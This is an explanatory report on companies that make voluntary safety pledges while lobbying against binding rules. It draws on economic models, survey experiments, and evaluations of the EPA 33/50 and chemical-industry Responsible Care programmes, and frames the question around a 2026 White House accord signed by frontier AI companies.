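# Voluntary safety pledges alongside lobbying against binding rules: past industries and AI companies

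## What counts as a pledge, as lobbying, and as a pledge that held

Companies criticized for harmful products often promise publicly to restrain themselves, and many work at the same time to stop, weaken or delay laws that would require the same restraint. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House that called for outside evaluators and independent board oversight of their artificial intelligence (AI), and that President Trump described as "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In the same quarter, major AI companies facing the prospect of greater regulation sharply increased their spending on lobbyists, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO).

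Those two facts do not by themselves show bad faith. A spending total does not show what the companies asked for, and the people involved did not all want the same thing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord and called it only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, treated it as all that was needed, as Basu reported. People have long asked whether this kind of pledge helps bring about a law or takes the place of one, and older industries provide much more evidence on this than AI companies do.

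### Pledges, rules and the ground between them

A voluntary pledge is a company's or industry's public promise of restraint that no law requires it to make or keep. Prakash uses nearly the same definition in *Factors in Firms and Industries Affecting the Outcomes of Voluntary Measures*, describing policies that firms adopt without being legally required to. A binding rule is a requirement that a court or regulator can enforce with a penalty or an order.

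Whether a document counts as a voluntary pledge depends on whether it is legally enforceable, and its title can mislead. Harrison points out in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* that some "voluntary agreements" between governments and industries, such as the Dutch environmental covenants, are contracts with legal force. A company that has signed one is under a binding rule. The White House accord is not legally binding on anyone, although Trump compared it to "a constitution".

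Pledges also differ in how much government pressure backs them. Harrison uses three categories from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In the first, a government negotiates an agreement with an industry, usually expecting the signatories to comply and often hinting at regulation if they do not. In the second, a government issues a challenge that any company can take up or ignore. In the third, companies draw up a code without government involvement, alone or through a trade association.

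When an industry runs such a code collectively, the arrangement is usually called self-regulation. Ofcom's *Identifying appropriate regulatory solutions* (2008), a policy statement by the British communications regulator, defines self-regulation as an arrangement in which industry administers a solution without formal government oversight or a specific legal backstop. In co-regulation, industry and the state share the work. In the simplest form, industry writes the rules and the state enforces them, though Ofcom notes that the split varies. OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015) uses "self-regulation" more loosely to include schemes with a government partner and even schemes that the law requires firms to join. Ofcom's narrower definition is better here because the looser one obscures whether anyone outside the industry can make a company comply, which is the point in dispute.

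An arrangement can move from one category to another. The American toy industry wrote a safety standard in 1976, and the US Consumer Product Safety Commission later made it mandatory. Conversely, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed a rule in 2010 against "bill shock", the unexpectedly large mobile phone bill, but a voluntary code took its place. The wireless trade association revised its own code the next year to promise customers free usage alerts, and the FCC put its rule on hold, reserving the right to act if companies broke the code. Both cases come from the OECD study. The phone case is an example of forestalling, in which a pledge makes a binding rule less likely, weaker or later. Forestalling is not always bad for the public, since phone customers were promised alerts sooner than a contested rule might have brought them.

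Lobbying usually means pressing a case with officials and legislators. Here it also covers election spending and lawsuits, because companies can also use these to shape or stop a binding rule. Lawsuits are common. Prakash cites an estimate that opponents take to court 70 per cent of the decisions in which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) imposes fixed requirements. Some AI companies have lobbied for rules, so each case needs checking for whether the company supported or opposed the rule.

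### Three meanings of "held"

People who say a pledge held may mean any of three things. Compliance is whether the companies did what they promised. Effect is whether the harm fell, and how much of the fall the pledge caused. Durability is whether the promise lasted once keeping it became costly.

Suppose that ten paint makers promise to halve their use of a solvent that damages their workers' lungs, and after five years all ten have done so. Compliance is complete, but the makers have switched to an equally harmful substitute and the clinics near the factories see as many patients as before, so the pledge has had no effect on workers' health. In the sixth year the price of the substitute doubles and seven of the ten makers return to the old solvent, so compliance was not durable either. If the makers had instead ignored their promise from the start, but a new law on factory ventilation had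 cut lung disease by a third, anyone who looked only at the clinics would think that the pledge had worked.

The switch to another poison is a realistic possibility. Canada has required factories since 1993 to report what they release into the environment, in the hope that publicity would shame them into releasing less. From 1993 to 1998, releases at the reporting sites fell by 30 per cent by weight, but they rose by 9 per cent when Harrison and a colleague weighted each substance by its toxicity.

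Compliance is often hard to establish because nobody keeps the records, though it should be the easiest of the three. Harrison cites a European Commission study of 137 voluntary environmental agreements, of which 118 did not require firms to report their monitoring results and 47 did not require any monitoring. Sometimes a government checks for itself. British payday lenders adopted industry standards in 2012, and a government survey of borrowers the following year showed that the lenders were not fully keeping to them, according to the OECD study.

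Judging whether a pledge is durable takes time and a change in circumstances. A promise to save energy may last for decades simply because it saves money, so its survival is little evidence of restraint. A pledge is tested when a competitor gains by ignoring it, or when a product it would hold back turns out to be very profitable. Many pledges expire before either happens.

### The missing comparison group

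A fall in harm in the years after companies sign a pledge does not prove that the pledge worked, although it is the most common evidence offered. The harm may have been falling already, or laws may have reduced it. The companies that signed may also have been the ones that were going to improve anyway, a problem researchers call self-selection. The comparison needs a second group, as similar as possible to the first, that made no pledge.

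The EPA's 33/50 programme shows how much difference this can make. In 1991 the agency invited companies to reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, aiming to cut the national total from its 1988 level by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995. To join, a company only had to write a letter pledging some reduction. It received a certificate of appreciation and faced no penalty for dropping out. Only 13 per cent of the companies the EPA contacted agreed to take part, yet the country reached the 50 per cent goal a year early, and by 1995 releases had fallen by 55 per cent. Many people, including the EPA, cited the programme as proof of what voluntary action could do.

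Because a separate law made factories report their releases whether or not they joined, Harrison could take the 55 per cent apart:

| What one credits to the programme | Fall by 1995 |
|---|---|
| Every reduction since 1988 | 55% of 1988 releases |
| Only reductions after 1990, the last year before the programme | 47% of 1990 releases |
| Only the part of these that came from companies that joined | 32% of 1990 releases |
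| Only what joiners did beyond the rate of non-joiners | 11% of 1990 releases |

The last figure comes from the difference between the joiners' and non-joiners' reductions. Between 1990 and 1995 the joiners reduced their releases by 55 per cent and the non-joiners by 36 per cent, a gap of 19 percentage points. The joiners accounted for somewhat under three-fifths of all releases in 1990, and 19 per cent of that share is about 11 per cent of the total.

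Harrison thinks even 11 per cent is probably too generous, since companies already planning deep reductions had good reason to join and take credit for them. The programme may instead have done more than the gap between joiners and non-joiners suggests, if some non-joiners read the EPA's letter as a veiled threat and reduced their releases because of it. Harrison considers this possible but less likely, because releases were already falling steeply before the programme began.

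Prakash, writing in the same book, counts 33/50 as a success. Releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 15.4 per cent from 1988 to 1990 and by 46.9 per cent from 1990 to 1995, while releases of other reportable chemicals fell by only 25.3 per cent over the later period. Because the first period lasted two years and the second five, the yearly rates differ less than the totals. Releases fell on average by about 8 per cent a year before the programme and 12 per cent a year during it. Two of the 17 chemicals were also covered by the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, and according to the EPA these two accounted for 27 per cent of the reductions from 1990 to 1995. The treaty therefore probably caused some of the acceleration.

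A stricter test compares only plants whose parent companies had joined 33/50. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, studied 2,034 such plants, belonging to 197 companies, and compared those that had made their own commitment to the EPA with those that had not. Making the commitment was not associated with lower releases of the 17 chemicals. However, a parent company that took its pledge seriously could have cleaned up all its plants, committed or not, and this comparison would miss that improvement. Vidovic and Khanna also report that an earlier study by Bi and Khanna, which included plants of companies outside the programme, found a significant decline among participants. The question remains open, but the contribution of 33/50 was probably much closer to zero than to 55 per cent.

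Companies can also choose a base year that makes their reductions look larger. In a Canadian programme of the 1990s to reduce toxic releases, each facility chose its own base year, which could be as early as 1988. Participants reported that releases had fallen 67 per cent by the end of 1998, but Harrison found that about half of that fall came before the programme began. Asking companies what they would have done without a pledge does not solve this problem, because a company that hopes to avoid a rule has a reason to give an answer that favours it.

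For pledges that accompany lobbying, the most important comparison is with what a binding rule would have achieved, though it is also harder to make than the others. Harrison observes that supporters of voluntary programmes tend to count any improvement on the present as a success, while critics of regulation measure it against perfect compliance and perfect efficiency. If a pledge reduces a harm by a tenth but prevents a law that would have halved it, the pledge has left the public worse off, even though the companies kept their word and the harm fell. If no law was likely, the same reduction is a gain.

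### Which industries, and why these

The historical evidence comes from six industries: chemical makers, nuclear power operators, tobacco companies, makers of ozone-depleting chemicals (led by DuPont), carmakers and British food companies. Each industry meets three conditions: its companies made a documented pledge, there is evidence that they opposed a binding rule, and someone measured an outcome relevant to the pledge.

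These six cases are well known and not a random sample. Researchers tend to study pledges where there has been a disaster, a court case that opened company files, or a public database. Pledges that worked without incident or were forgotten get little study. Requiring a measured outcome biases the selection further, because it excludes the many agreements that never required monitoring, which may well have performed worse. Other collections have their own biases. The OECD study draws on 23 examples of self-regulation, most of which had not been independently evaluated, and it acknowledges leaving out areas where self-regulation had failed. The six cases can show how a pledge came to hold or fail and which conditions were present, but not how likely the next pledge is to hold.

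### Frontier AI and safety frameworks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests its models for, such as breaking into computer networks, and what it will do if it finds them, such as delaying a release or tightening security. The framework is a voluntary pledge wherever no law requires the company to publish or follow it.

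The White House accord is a joint pledge by several of these companies. Its full title refers to "super intelligence", but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that this is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. On 3 December 2026 the chairs of the administration's AI task force and the company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's central goals, including the end of that month for hiring external safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). It will be simple to check whether the companies met that deadline but much harder to judge the accord's effect, because no public register records AI harms each year, as the American and Canadian registers do for toxic releases, and because the signers include most of the leading American developers, which leaves few comparable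 companies outside the accord.

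## Why a company would promise restraint and fight a rule at the same time

Companies are sometimes open about why they promise restraint. Herbert Phillips, technical director of the American association of home appliance manufacturers, said that the only way for his industry to avoid regulation was "to move faster than the government". *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett 1998; journal version 2000) quotes him before presenting an economic model of pledges. In this view, pledges and lobbying both make a law less likely, and a company can use both.

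### What doing both can save

Suppose a rule would cost a company 100 and has a 60 per cent chance of passing. If the company does nothing, its expected cost is 60 per cent of 100, or 60. It can also lobby for 10, make and keep a pledge for 15, or do both.

| What the company does | Spending | Chance of the rule | Expected cost of the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60% | 60 | 60 |
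| Lobbies | 10 | 40% | 40 | 50 |
| Pledges | 15 | 20% | 20 | 35 |
| Lobbies and pledges | 25 | 8% | 8 | 33 |

Doing both is cheapest, but only by 2. Lobbying alone cuts the chance of a binding rule by a third, and the pledge alone cuts it by two-thirds. If those proportions held when the company did both, the chance would be about 13 per cent and the total cost would be 38, so the company would do better with the pledge alone. Adding lobbying pays only if it brings the chance below 10 per cent, which requires each to make the other more effective. That is plausible, because a lobbyist can point to the pledge to give a wavering legislator a reason to vote no.

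If the chance of a rule falls to zero, perhaps because the national legislature has barred rules of that kind, the pledge still costs 15 but no longer saves anything, so the company is better off without it. If the pledge always removes two-thirds of the chance of a rule, it is worth 15 only while that chance would otherwise be above 22.5 per cent. A company that cared only about avoiding a rule would drop its pledge once the threat had passed, provided that breaking it cost little.

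### How a pledge can keep citizens from campaigning

The example simply assumes that a pledge makes a rule less likely. Maxwell and colleagues offer a reason why it would. Their model has a polluting industry and the citizens who buy its products and live with its pollution, and they act in this order:

1. The firms choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, which may be none.
2. The citizens see what the firms have done and decide whether to campaign for a law. If they campaign, both sides lobby, and the balance between them settles how much more the law requires.
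3. The firms make and sell their goods, bearing the cost of every cut they have promised or the law demands.

The result depends on citizens' organising cost. Before they can lobby, citizens have to learn what the pollution does to them, find out which remedies work and agree on a strategy. Firms are fewer and already know what a rule would cost them, so the model sets their organising cost at zero.

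Let *V* be the voluntary cut and *M* the further cut that a law would require if citizens campaigned. Each citizen would spend *m* on lobbying and *f* as a share of the organising cost, and *U* is the benefit a citizen gets from a given total cut. Citizens stay at home when

*U*(*V*) ≥ *U*(*V* + *M*) − *m* − *f*

Citizens accept the pledge if it is worth at least as much to them as the pledge and a law together, minus the cost of getting the law. Firms can therefore promise less than a law would require, and they choose the smallest promise that keeps citizens from pushing for a law. Firms make this promise only if it costs them less than promising nothing, fighting the law, and complying with the law that results.

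If organising is very expensive, citizens will not campaign whatever the firms do, so the firms promise nothing. As organising gets cheaper, the firms have to promise more to prevent a campaign. If it becomes very cheap, the promise needed may cost them more than a fight over the law, so they make no pledge and risk regulation. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that a government that pays for citizens' advocates can leave both sides worse off, because it may replace a cheap pledge with an expensive fight.

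The model also shows when a pledge benefits everyone. Suppose a law would be worth 50 to the people of a town and campaigning for it would cost them 20, for a net gain of 30. A pledge worth exactly 30 would not stop them from campaigning. The model treats pledges as binding, so the townspeople could keep what the firms had already given and campaign for more from a better starting point. The pledge has to be worth more than that improved alternative, which leaves the townspeople with more than 30. The firms gain too, or they would not have made the offer. The result holds as long as lobbying by one side does not much change how effective the other side's lobbying is.

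"Everyone gains" here means that everyone does better than they would in the political fight, which is a low standard. Because citizens outnumber firms, each citizen is more tempted to leave the campaigning to others, and in the model the fight produces a weaker law than would be best for society. A pledge can be closer to that best level than the law would be, or further from it.

The most important assumption for judging real pledges is that pledges bind. Maxwell and colleagues have in mind a cleaner process built into a factory, a legal right over a forest sold to an environmental group, or a brand tied so closely to a promise that the company cannot break it. A promise in a press release is much easier to withdraw. If the firms can drop it after the campaign ends, the townspeople may have given up their 30 for nothing.

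In the model, a successful pledge prevents the lobbying fight, so the model does not fully explain why companies do both. It predicts that if citizens campaign anyway, firms that have pledged will lobby harder than firms that have not, because each further cut costs more than the last. The citizens will lobby less, because the pledge has already dealt with part of the problem. Real companies cannot know in advance whether a pledge will be enough, and a pledge that satisfies voters in one state may not satisfy voters in another, so companies can be expected to pledge and keep their lobbyists.

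### Why companies in the same industry pledge together

When a law fails to pass, every company in the industry avoids its costs, including those that promised nothing. Suppose that ten companies like the one in the example share a pledge. If one company's departure would raise the chance of a rule only from 20 to 25 per cent, that company saves 15 by leaving and adds 5 to its expected costs, so it leaves. It stays if its departure would make the pledge collapse and return the chance to 60 per cent, because its expected costs would then rise by 40.

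Maxwell and colleagues find the same thing in their model. Companies that cannot coordinate can still forestall a law, but only with pledges small enough that each company's share is decisive. In some cases they pledge nothing, even though a coordinated industry would have pledged. The economists therefore favour letting competitors agree on voluntary limits, which antitrust law might otherwise discourage. Having more companies makes free-riding worse, but it can also change how strict a law the industry faces, so the model does not predict whether crowded industries pledge more or less. Maxwell and colleagues cite a study by Arora and Cason that found more voluntary cuts in industries with many competitors.

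### The test on toxic releases

The model predicts that firms restrain themselves more where a law is more likely. Maxwell and colleagues tested this on the 17 chemicals of the 33/50 programme, using data for each American state from 1987 to 1992. They divided releases by the value of goods shipped from the seven industries that released most of the chemicals. They measured the threat of regulation by membership per head of the environmental groups Sierra Club and Natural Resources Defense Council, since people who already belong to a group can organise more easily. Because pollution may affect how many people join, they used membership predicted from each state's education, voting and other characteristics.

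States with more expected members had lower releases per dollar of goods and reduced their releases more over the period. Similarly, Innes and Sam (2008) found that firms were more likely to join 33/50 if they operated in states with larger environmentalist constituencies.

The results fit the theory, but also other explanations. A state with many educated, environmentally minded voters may also have plant managers who share their views, or inspectors who are stricter about other pollutants. Predicting membership from education and voting does not rule this out. The 1998 paper also attributes a 40 per cent national fall in releases to the threat of regulation. The Montreal Protocol probably caused part of that fall, though it does not easily explain why some states did better than others.

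Maxwell and colleagues also expected the public register of toxic releases to push companies to act, because it made it easier for citizens to find out what was in their air and water. Release rates converged across every state except Montana after the register began, which is consistent with the model, but nobody has comparable figures from before 1987. The study also measures only how much companies released, so it cannot show that their restraint prevented any law.

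### Whether pledges change people's minds about a law

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) asked people who might demand or pass a law how they would respond to a pledge. They surveyed 2,374 supporters of the Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group; 1,722 people who had signed a petition on climate change; 1,708 members of the general public; and two groups of government officials, 923 in 2015 and 608 in 2016.

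The questions covered strict rules on subjects such as tuna fishing, insecticides and car fuel efficiency. On plastic packaging, each person read a short argument for and against a ban on plastic food and drink containers and said how much they supported it. They then read that either all manufacturers or only half of them had voluntarily agreed to use a minimum share of recycled content, and answered again. The minimum was either 70 per cent (a deep pledge) or 30 per cent (a shallow one). Most companies at the time used well under 10 per cent recycled content.

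Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, give the changes in support on a scale from 0 to 100. These are from people's answers to the first pledge they read about:

| Group | All companies, deep pledge | All companies, shallow pledge | Half of companies, deep pledge | Half of companies, shallow pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
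| Audubon supporters | −20 | −15 | −6 | −4 |
| Petition signers | −20 | −12 | −3 | −1 |
| Officials, 2015 | −12 | −8 | −2 | −1 |

The number of companies taking part mattered far more than how much they promised. A shallow pledge by the whole industry had 60 to 75 per cent of the effect of a deep one, while a deep pledge by half the industry did very little. Members of the public reacted the same way. In two further experiments in 2018, each with about 2,000 people, they did not distinguish between deep and shallow pledges at all.

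The last few companies to join made a large difference. In the 2016 survey, officials' support for the rule fell by 4 points when they read that 50 per cent of an industry had made a pledge, 2 points at 55 per cent, 4 at 75 per cent, 8 at 95 per cent and 14 at 100 per cent. Going from 95 per cent to the whole industry therefore added 6 points, almost as much as the 8 points from all the participation before it. This could ease the free-riding problem, because a company that leaves a complete pledge visibly damages it. It also gives the organisers a reason to weaken the terms until the most reluctant company will sign.

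Malhotra (2019) describes simulations of political contests based on these opinions. Supporters of a strict rule won 68 per cent of the time when companies had promised nothing, 16 per cent when the whole industry had made a shallow pledge, and 4 per cent when it had made a deep one. These figures come from simulations rather than a count of real bills, but if they are even roughly right, an industry that only wants to avoid a law has little reason to make a deep pledge rather than a shallow one.

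The surveys probably overstate how well pledges work in politics, because they presented each pledge as something companies would actually do and did not mention that the same companies might be lobbying against the rule. In a real dispute, opponents would question whether companies would keep the pledge and point out any lobbying. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, notes that supporters of regulation commonly call voluntary commitments little more than greenwashing, a show of environmental concern without much behind it. The proposed rules were also severe, so someone who stopped supporting a ban might still have wanted a milder law. Only about 9 per cent of the officials contacted in 2015 and 6 per cent in 2016 completed the survey, and most of those who did worked in local government, so the results are weak evidence about members of Congress.

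Pledges can also increase support for regulation. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the research as contradictory. Industry-wide efforts can reduce support for a strict rule, but another study found that commitments by individual firms moderately increased support for regulation. The two findings may be compatible. A company that acts alone shows that restraint is affordable, while its competitors' conduct remains a reason for a law that would look less necessary if they all acted.

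### Pledges made under threat of a boycott

Companies also make pledges when no law is in prospect, as many did under American climate programmes in the 1990s, so forestalling laws cannot be the whole explanation. Pressure from activists may be another reason. In the example, a company might face no chance of a rule but a 30 per cent chance of a boycott that would cost it 60. Its expected loss would be 18, so a pledge that costs 15 and prevents the boycott would be worth making.

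*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) combines the threats of a boycott and of regulation in one model with a firm, an activist and a regulator. The firm can commit itself to permanent restraint at any moment (USApp, *Boycotts are more likely to be effective*, 2018). Without an active regulator, firms restrain themselves to prevent or end a boycott, and the activist gains at the firm's expense. When a regulator is active, firms restrain themselves to forestall a rule, and the option of settling matters privately helps the firm and harms the activist.

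Egorov and Harstad also find that self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay. If the harm grows during the delay, the public may lose more than it saves on administration. They consider their model consistent with the United States relying more on self-regulation and activism and Europe relying more on public regulation, although many other differences between the two could also explain this pattern.

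### Other motives, and how to tell them apart

A company may sincerely intend to restrain itself and still think a particular bill is bad. Suppose a chemical company tests its products carefully, and a bill would require a testing method its scientists consider obsolete. The company can fight the bill and still keep its promise.

Free-riding by rivals can also lead a company to promise restraint and oppose a binding rule. A company willing to accept higher costs if its competitors do too may join a shared pledge, then find that the others benefit from the pledge's reputation without keeping to it. It may respond by weakening its own promise or by asking for a law. But if the proposed law would cover domestic factories and exempt imports, the company has reason to oppose it.

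A company ahead of its industry may want a rule because the rule would bind its competitors. If the company has already paid for a cleaner process, a law requiring that process would cost it little and its rivals a lot. The company may therefore lobby hard for one bill and hard against another. The public can benefit from this self-interest, but the company may also ask for requirements that do little for safety and mainly keep new competitors out.

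Companies often say they make promises to please customers and staff, and some do. But Malhotra points out that some research suggests consumers care mostly about price.

Nobody can observe motives directly, but they lead to different behaviour:

| Motive | Position on a law that requires only what the company has pledged | The pledge once the threat of a law fades | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
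| Forestalling | Opposes it or asks for delay | Weakens or lapses | Recruits the whole industry on modest terms |
| Sincere restraint, with a dispute about the rule | Accepts it, perhaps with changes in drafting | Continues | Publishes the amendments it would accept |
| Worry about free-riding rivals | Supports it if it covers those rivals | Continues only while rivals keep up | Wants outside verification of every member |
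| Wanting to bind competitors | Supports it | Usually continues, since the company has already paid | Favours standards close to its own practice |

The company's position on a law that copies its pledge is probably the most useful sign of whether it intends to keep the pledge, because such a law leaves no dispute over what the rule should contain. Opposing the law still doesn't prove bad faith, since a company that fully intends to keep its word may worry about lawsuits, paperwork or a standard that the legislature will be slow to update. Those objections are more believable if the company proposes another enforceable rule of similar strength.

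Public support for a law can also be weak evidence that a company wants it. A company risks nothing by endorsing a bill that has no chance of passing, so its statements while the vote is close are better evidence. The company may belong to a trade association that lobbies against the bill it has endorsed, and both the endorsement and the lobbying count as evidence. Within one company, the people who wrote the pledge and the people who hire the lobbyists may want different things.

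A good test of why a company made a pledge is whether it keeps the pledge after the threat of a binding rule has passed, though companies also keep or break promises for reasons other than their original motive. This test can take years, and by then the bill will have failed. Legislators who have to decide sooner can write the pledge into a bill and see which of its signers object.

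## Chemical makers: the Responsible Care programme

In December 1984 a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released toxic gas that killed thousands of people. Eight months later a toxic leak at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent 134 people to hospital. By the end of 1985, according to PBS's *Trade Secrets*, legislators in 35 American states were considering 100 "right-to-know" bills, which would make companies disclose the toxic chemicals they handled or released.

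The industry responded with Responsible Care, a code of conduct that Canadian chemical makers had introduced in 1986. The main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council), adopted it in October 1988, according to Debra Phillips, who later ran the programme. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) dates its ratification a year later. The association required every member to take part.

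Companies had a reason to act together. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Industry polls showed that people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. A company with a spotless record could therefore face a new law because of a competitor's accident.

### Codes without emission limits

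Members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes. The codes listed more than 100 management practices, covering matters from plant safety to the way customers handled the products. They described the procedures and specialist staff a company should have but set no pollution limits. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" and let each company decide the amount. As King and Lenox point out, a company could comply by redesigning a production line or by using less paper in its offices.

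Each year a company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. Nobody outside the company had to check it, whereas the nuclear operators' institute inspected its members' plants. The association's policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the codes, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled one for failing to meet them. This was partly because antitrust law restricts the penalties that competitors may impose on one another. The association relied instead on embarrassment, an approach one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Chief executives met regularly, and those from leading companies pressed those whose companies lagged behind.

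Many economists would expect free-riding to ruin such a programme, because outsiders cannot tell a diligent member from an idle one. Other scholars thought that peer pressure, new professional norms and shared technical knowledge could change behaviour without penalties. King and Lenox tested which view was right.

### Whether members cut pollution faster

A fair comparison could not simply penalise large plants or plants whose products are dirty to make. King and Lenox took releases of 246 chemicals from the Toxics Release Inventory, the federal register that also made it possible to evaluate the 33/50 programme. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each year and each narrow branch of the industry, they then estimated how a plant's expected emissions *Ê* depended on its size *s*, measured by its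 number of employees:

*Ê* = *α* + *β*₁*s* + *β*₂*s*²

A plant's relative emissions are its actual emissions minus *Ê*, put on a common scale. A positive score means the plant is dirtier than others of its size in the same branch. A company's score is the average of its plants' scores, weighted by production. If a company makes three-quarters of its output at a plant scoring +0.8 and the rest at a plant scoring −0.4, it scores +0.5.

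The data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Members tended to be larger, better known and more concentrated in chemicals than non-members, as expected of companies that depended on the industry's reputation. They also polluted more than other companies in their branch of the industry, and worked in branches that polluted more. This does not prove bad faith, because heavy polluters have the most to learn from their peers as well as the most to hide.

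King and Lenox then compared how much companies' scores improved from one year to the next, controlling for size, prominence, starting emissions and type of business. Members improved more slowly than non-members. But any lasting difference between the two groups that these controls miss would appear as an effect of the programme. For instance, members may have reported their releases more carefully, and so looked dirtier at the start than they were.

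A fixed-effects model removes such lasting differences by comparing each company only with itself, before and after it joined or left. In this model the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. However, few companies joined or left between 1990 and 1996, and those that were members throughout provide no before-and-after comparison, so the result is too imprecise to show that membership made no difference. King and Lenox were cautious about saying that the programme had slowed its members down, but more confident that it had not sped them up.

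The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned campaigners' attention to companies outside it. If it did, comparing members with non-members understates the programme's benefit to the public.

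### Correcting for who joined

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought the earlier study left the question open. It had used plants' own reports of yearly changes in output, which were unreliable because a plant whose output fell by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. It also could not fully separate the effect of joining from the reasons for joining. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger assembled new data on 1,523 companies and 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and measured toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee.

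To deal with self-selection, the researchers looked for circumstances that made a company more likely to join but did not directly affect pollution at the plant studied. Economists call these instruments. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining costs the whole company less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. Dow's plant in Louisiana then enters the programme for reasons that have nothing to do with Louisiana. This approach doesn't work for a company with only one plant, so they also used facts such as whether the company had belonged to the association before Responsible Care began.

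The method assumes that cleaner technology does not spread from the New Jersey plant to the Louisiana one, and that companies that joined the association early did not already run their plants differently. Statistical tests found no sign of a problem, though Gamper-Rabindran and Finger acknowledge that no test can prove an instrument valid.

Before the correction, membership was associated with roughly 20 per cent more pollution per employee. After it, the difference was 3 to 5 per cent, with a plausible range from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase. This was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so most of the original gap reflected which companies had joined. When the effect was estimated separately for different periods, members' pollution per employee was 7 to 9 per cent higher in some of them.

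Those figures come from a working paper. The version published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants, reported results that were worse for the programme. Members' plants emitted 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme, and 15.1 per cent more per employee. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4 per cent a year, so the gap equalled nearly four years of reductions. Neither version found that the programme reduced pollution, but the estimate changed so much between them that its direction is more reliable than its size.

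King and Lenox argue that a promise to pollute less could lead to more pollution because membership works like insurance. After an accident or a lawsuit, a company can point to the programme as evidence that it took care, and it can relax its efforts once outside pressure eases. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* provides some support for the first part of this explanation. It found that an accident at one company harmed other chemical companies more after a major industry crisis, but less after the industry had set up its programme. Members could therefore enjoy a better reputation whether or not their own emissions fell.

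### A better result on accidents

The programme also covered safety, where the result is more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital, using data on 2,963 plants over the same years. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 such accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3 per cent.

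The recorded figures do not show this on their face, because members had more accidents than non-members. The reduction appears only in comparison with an estimate of what would have happened at the same plants without the programme, which Finger and Gamper-Rabindran give in slides titled *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*

| Plants | Accidents per 100 plants a year |
|---|---|
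| Non-members, recorded | 1.12 |
| Members, recorded | 1.59 |
| Members, as the model predicts with the programme | 1.32 |
| Members, as the model predicts without it | 4.31 |

The 69 per cent estimate implies that, without the programme, members' plants would have been nearly four times as dangerous as non-members' plants. Members did run larger and more hazardous plants, but that is a big gap. The effect is also significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than researchers usually require, and there was no significant effect on fatal accidents. As its instrument for membership, the model used the share of a company's toxic releases that consisted of hazardous air pollutants. Companies with a high share had to install controls by law, so joining cost them little extra. If those companies also handled more dangerous materials, the estimate could be wrong.

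A second method, which matched members with similar-looking non-members, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. That is a fall of a little under a third relative to the members' recorded rate. Matching cannot account for differences missing from the data, but this smaller figure is easier to believe. Even a reduction of that size would have saved about $180 million a year.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the contrast with pollution by the costs and benefits of each improvement to the company. Safety often improves when senior managers pay attention to it, and the programme made chief executives sign reports and answer to their peers. Workers have their own reasons to cooperate, and fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs. Cutting toxic releases usually takes new equipment, and because the law did not limit several of the chemicals on the register,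 a company might gain nothing from the expense. On this account, the programme helped companies make improvements that were already in their financial interest but had little effect on pollution that was expensive to cut.

### Outside certification

In 2002 the association's board decided to require every member to have an outside auditor certify its management system, at headquarters and at its plants, and to publish performance data. When the *Duke Chronicle* reported Lenox's findings that year, the programme's vice president, Terry Yosie, pointed to these changes, including a new security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

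Phillips, writing in a trade magazine in 2006, gave three reasons: performance had levelled off in some areas, outsiders gave the programme little credit, and the law had come to cover most of what it required. In 1988, 87 per cent of Responsible Care's requirements went beyond regulation, but by 2002 only 25 per cent did. If the companies had hoped to prevent binding rules on these matters, they had largely failed, although the programme may have delayed or softened some of them. Members argued fiercely over certification. Some objected to the cost during a downturn, and others feared that paperwork would replace ethics.

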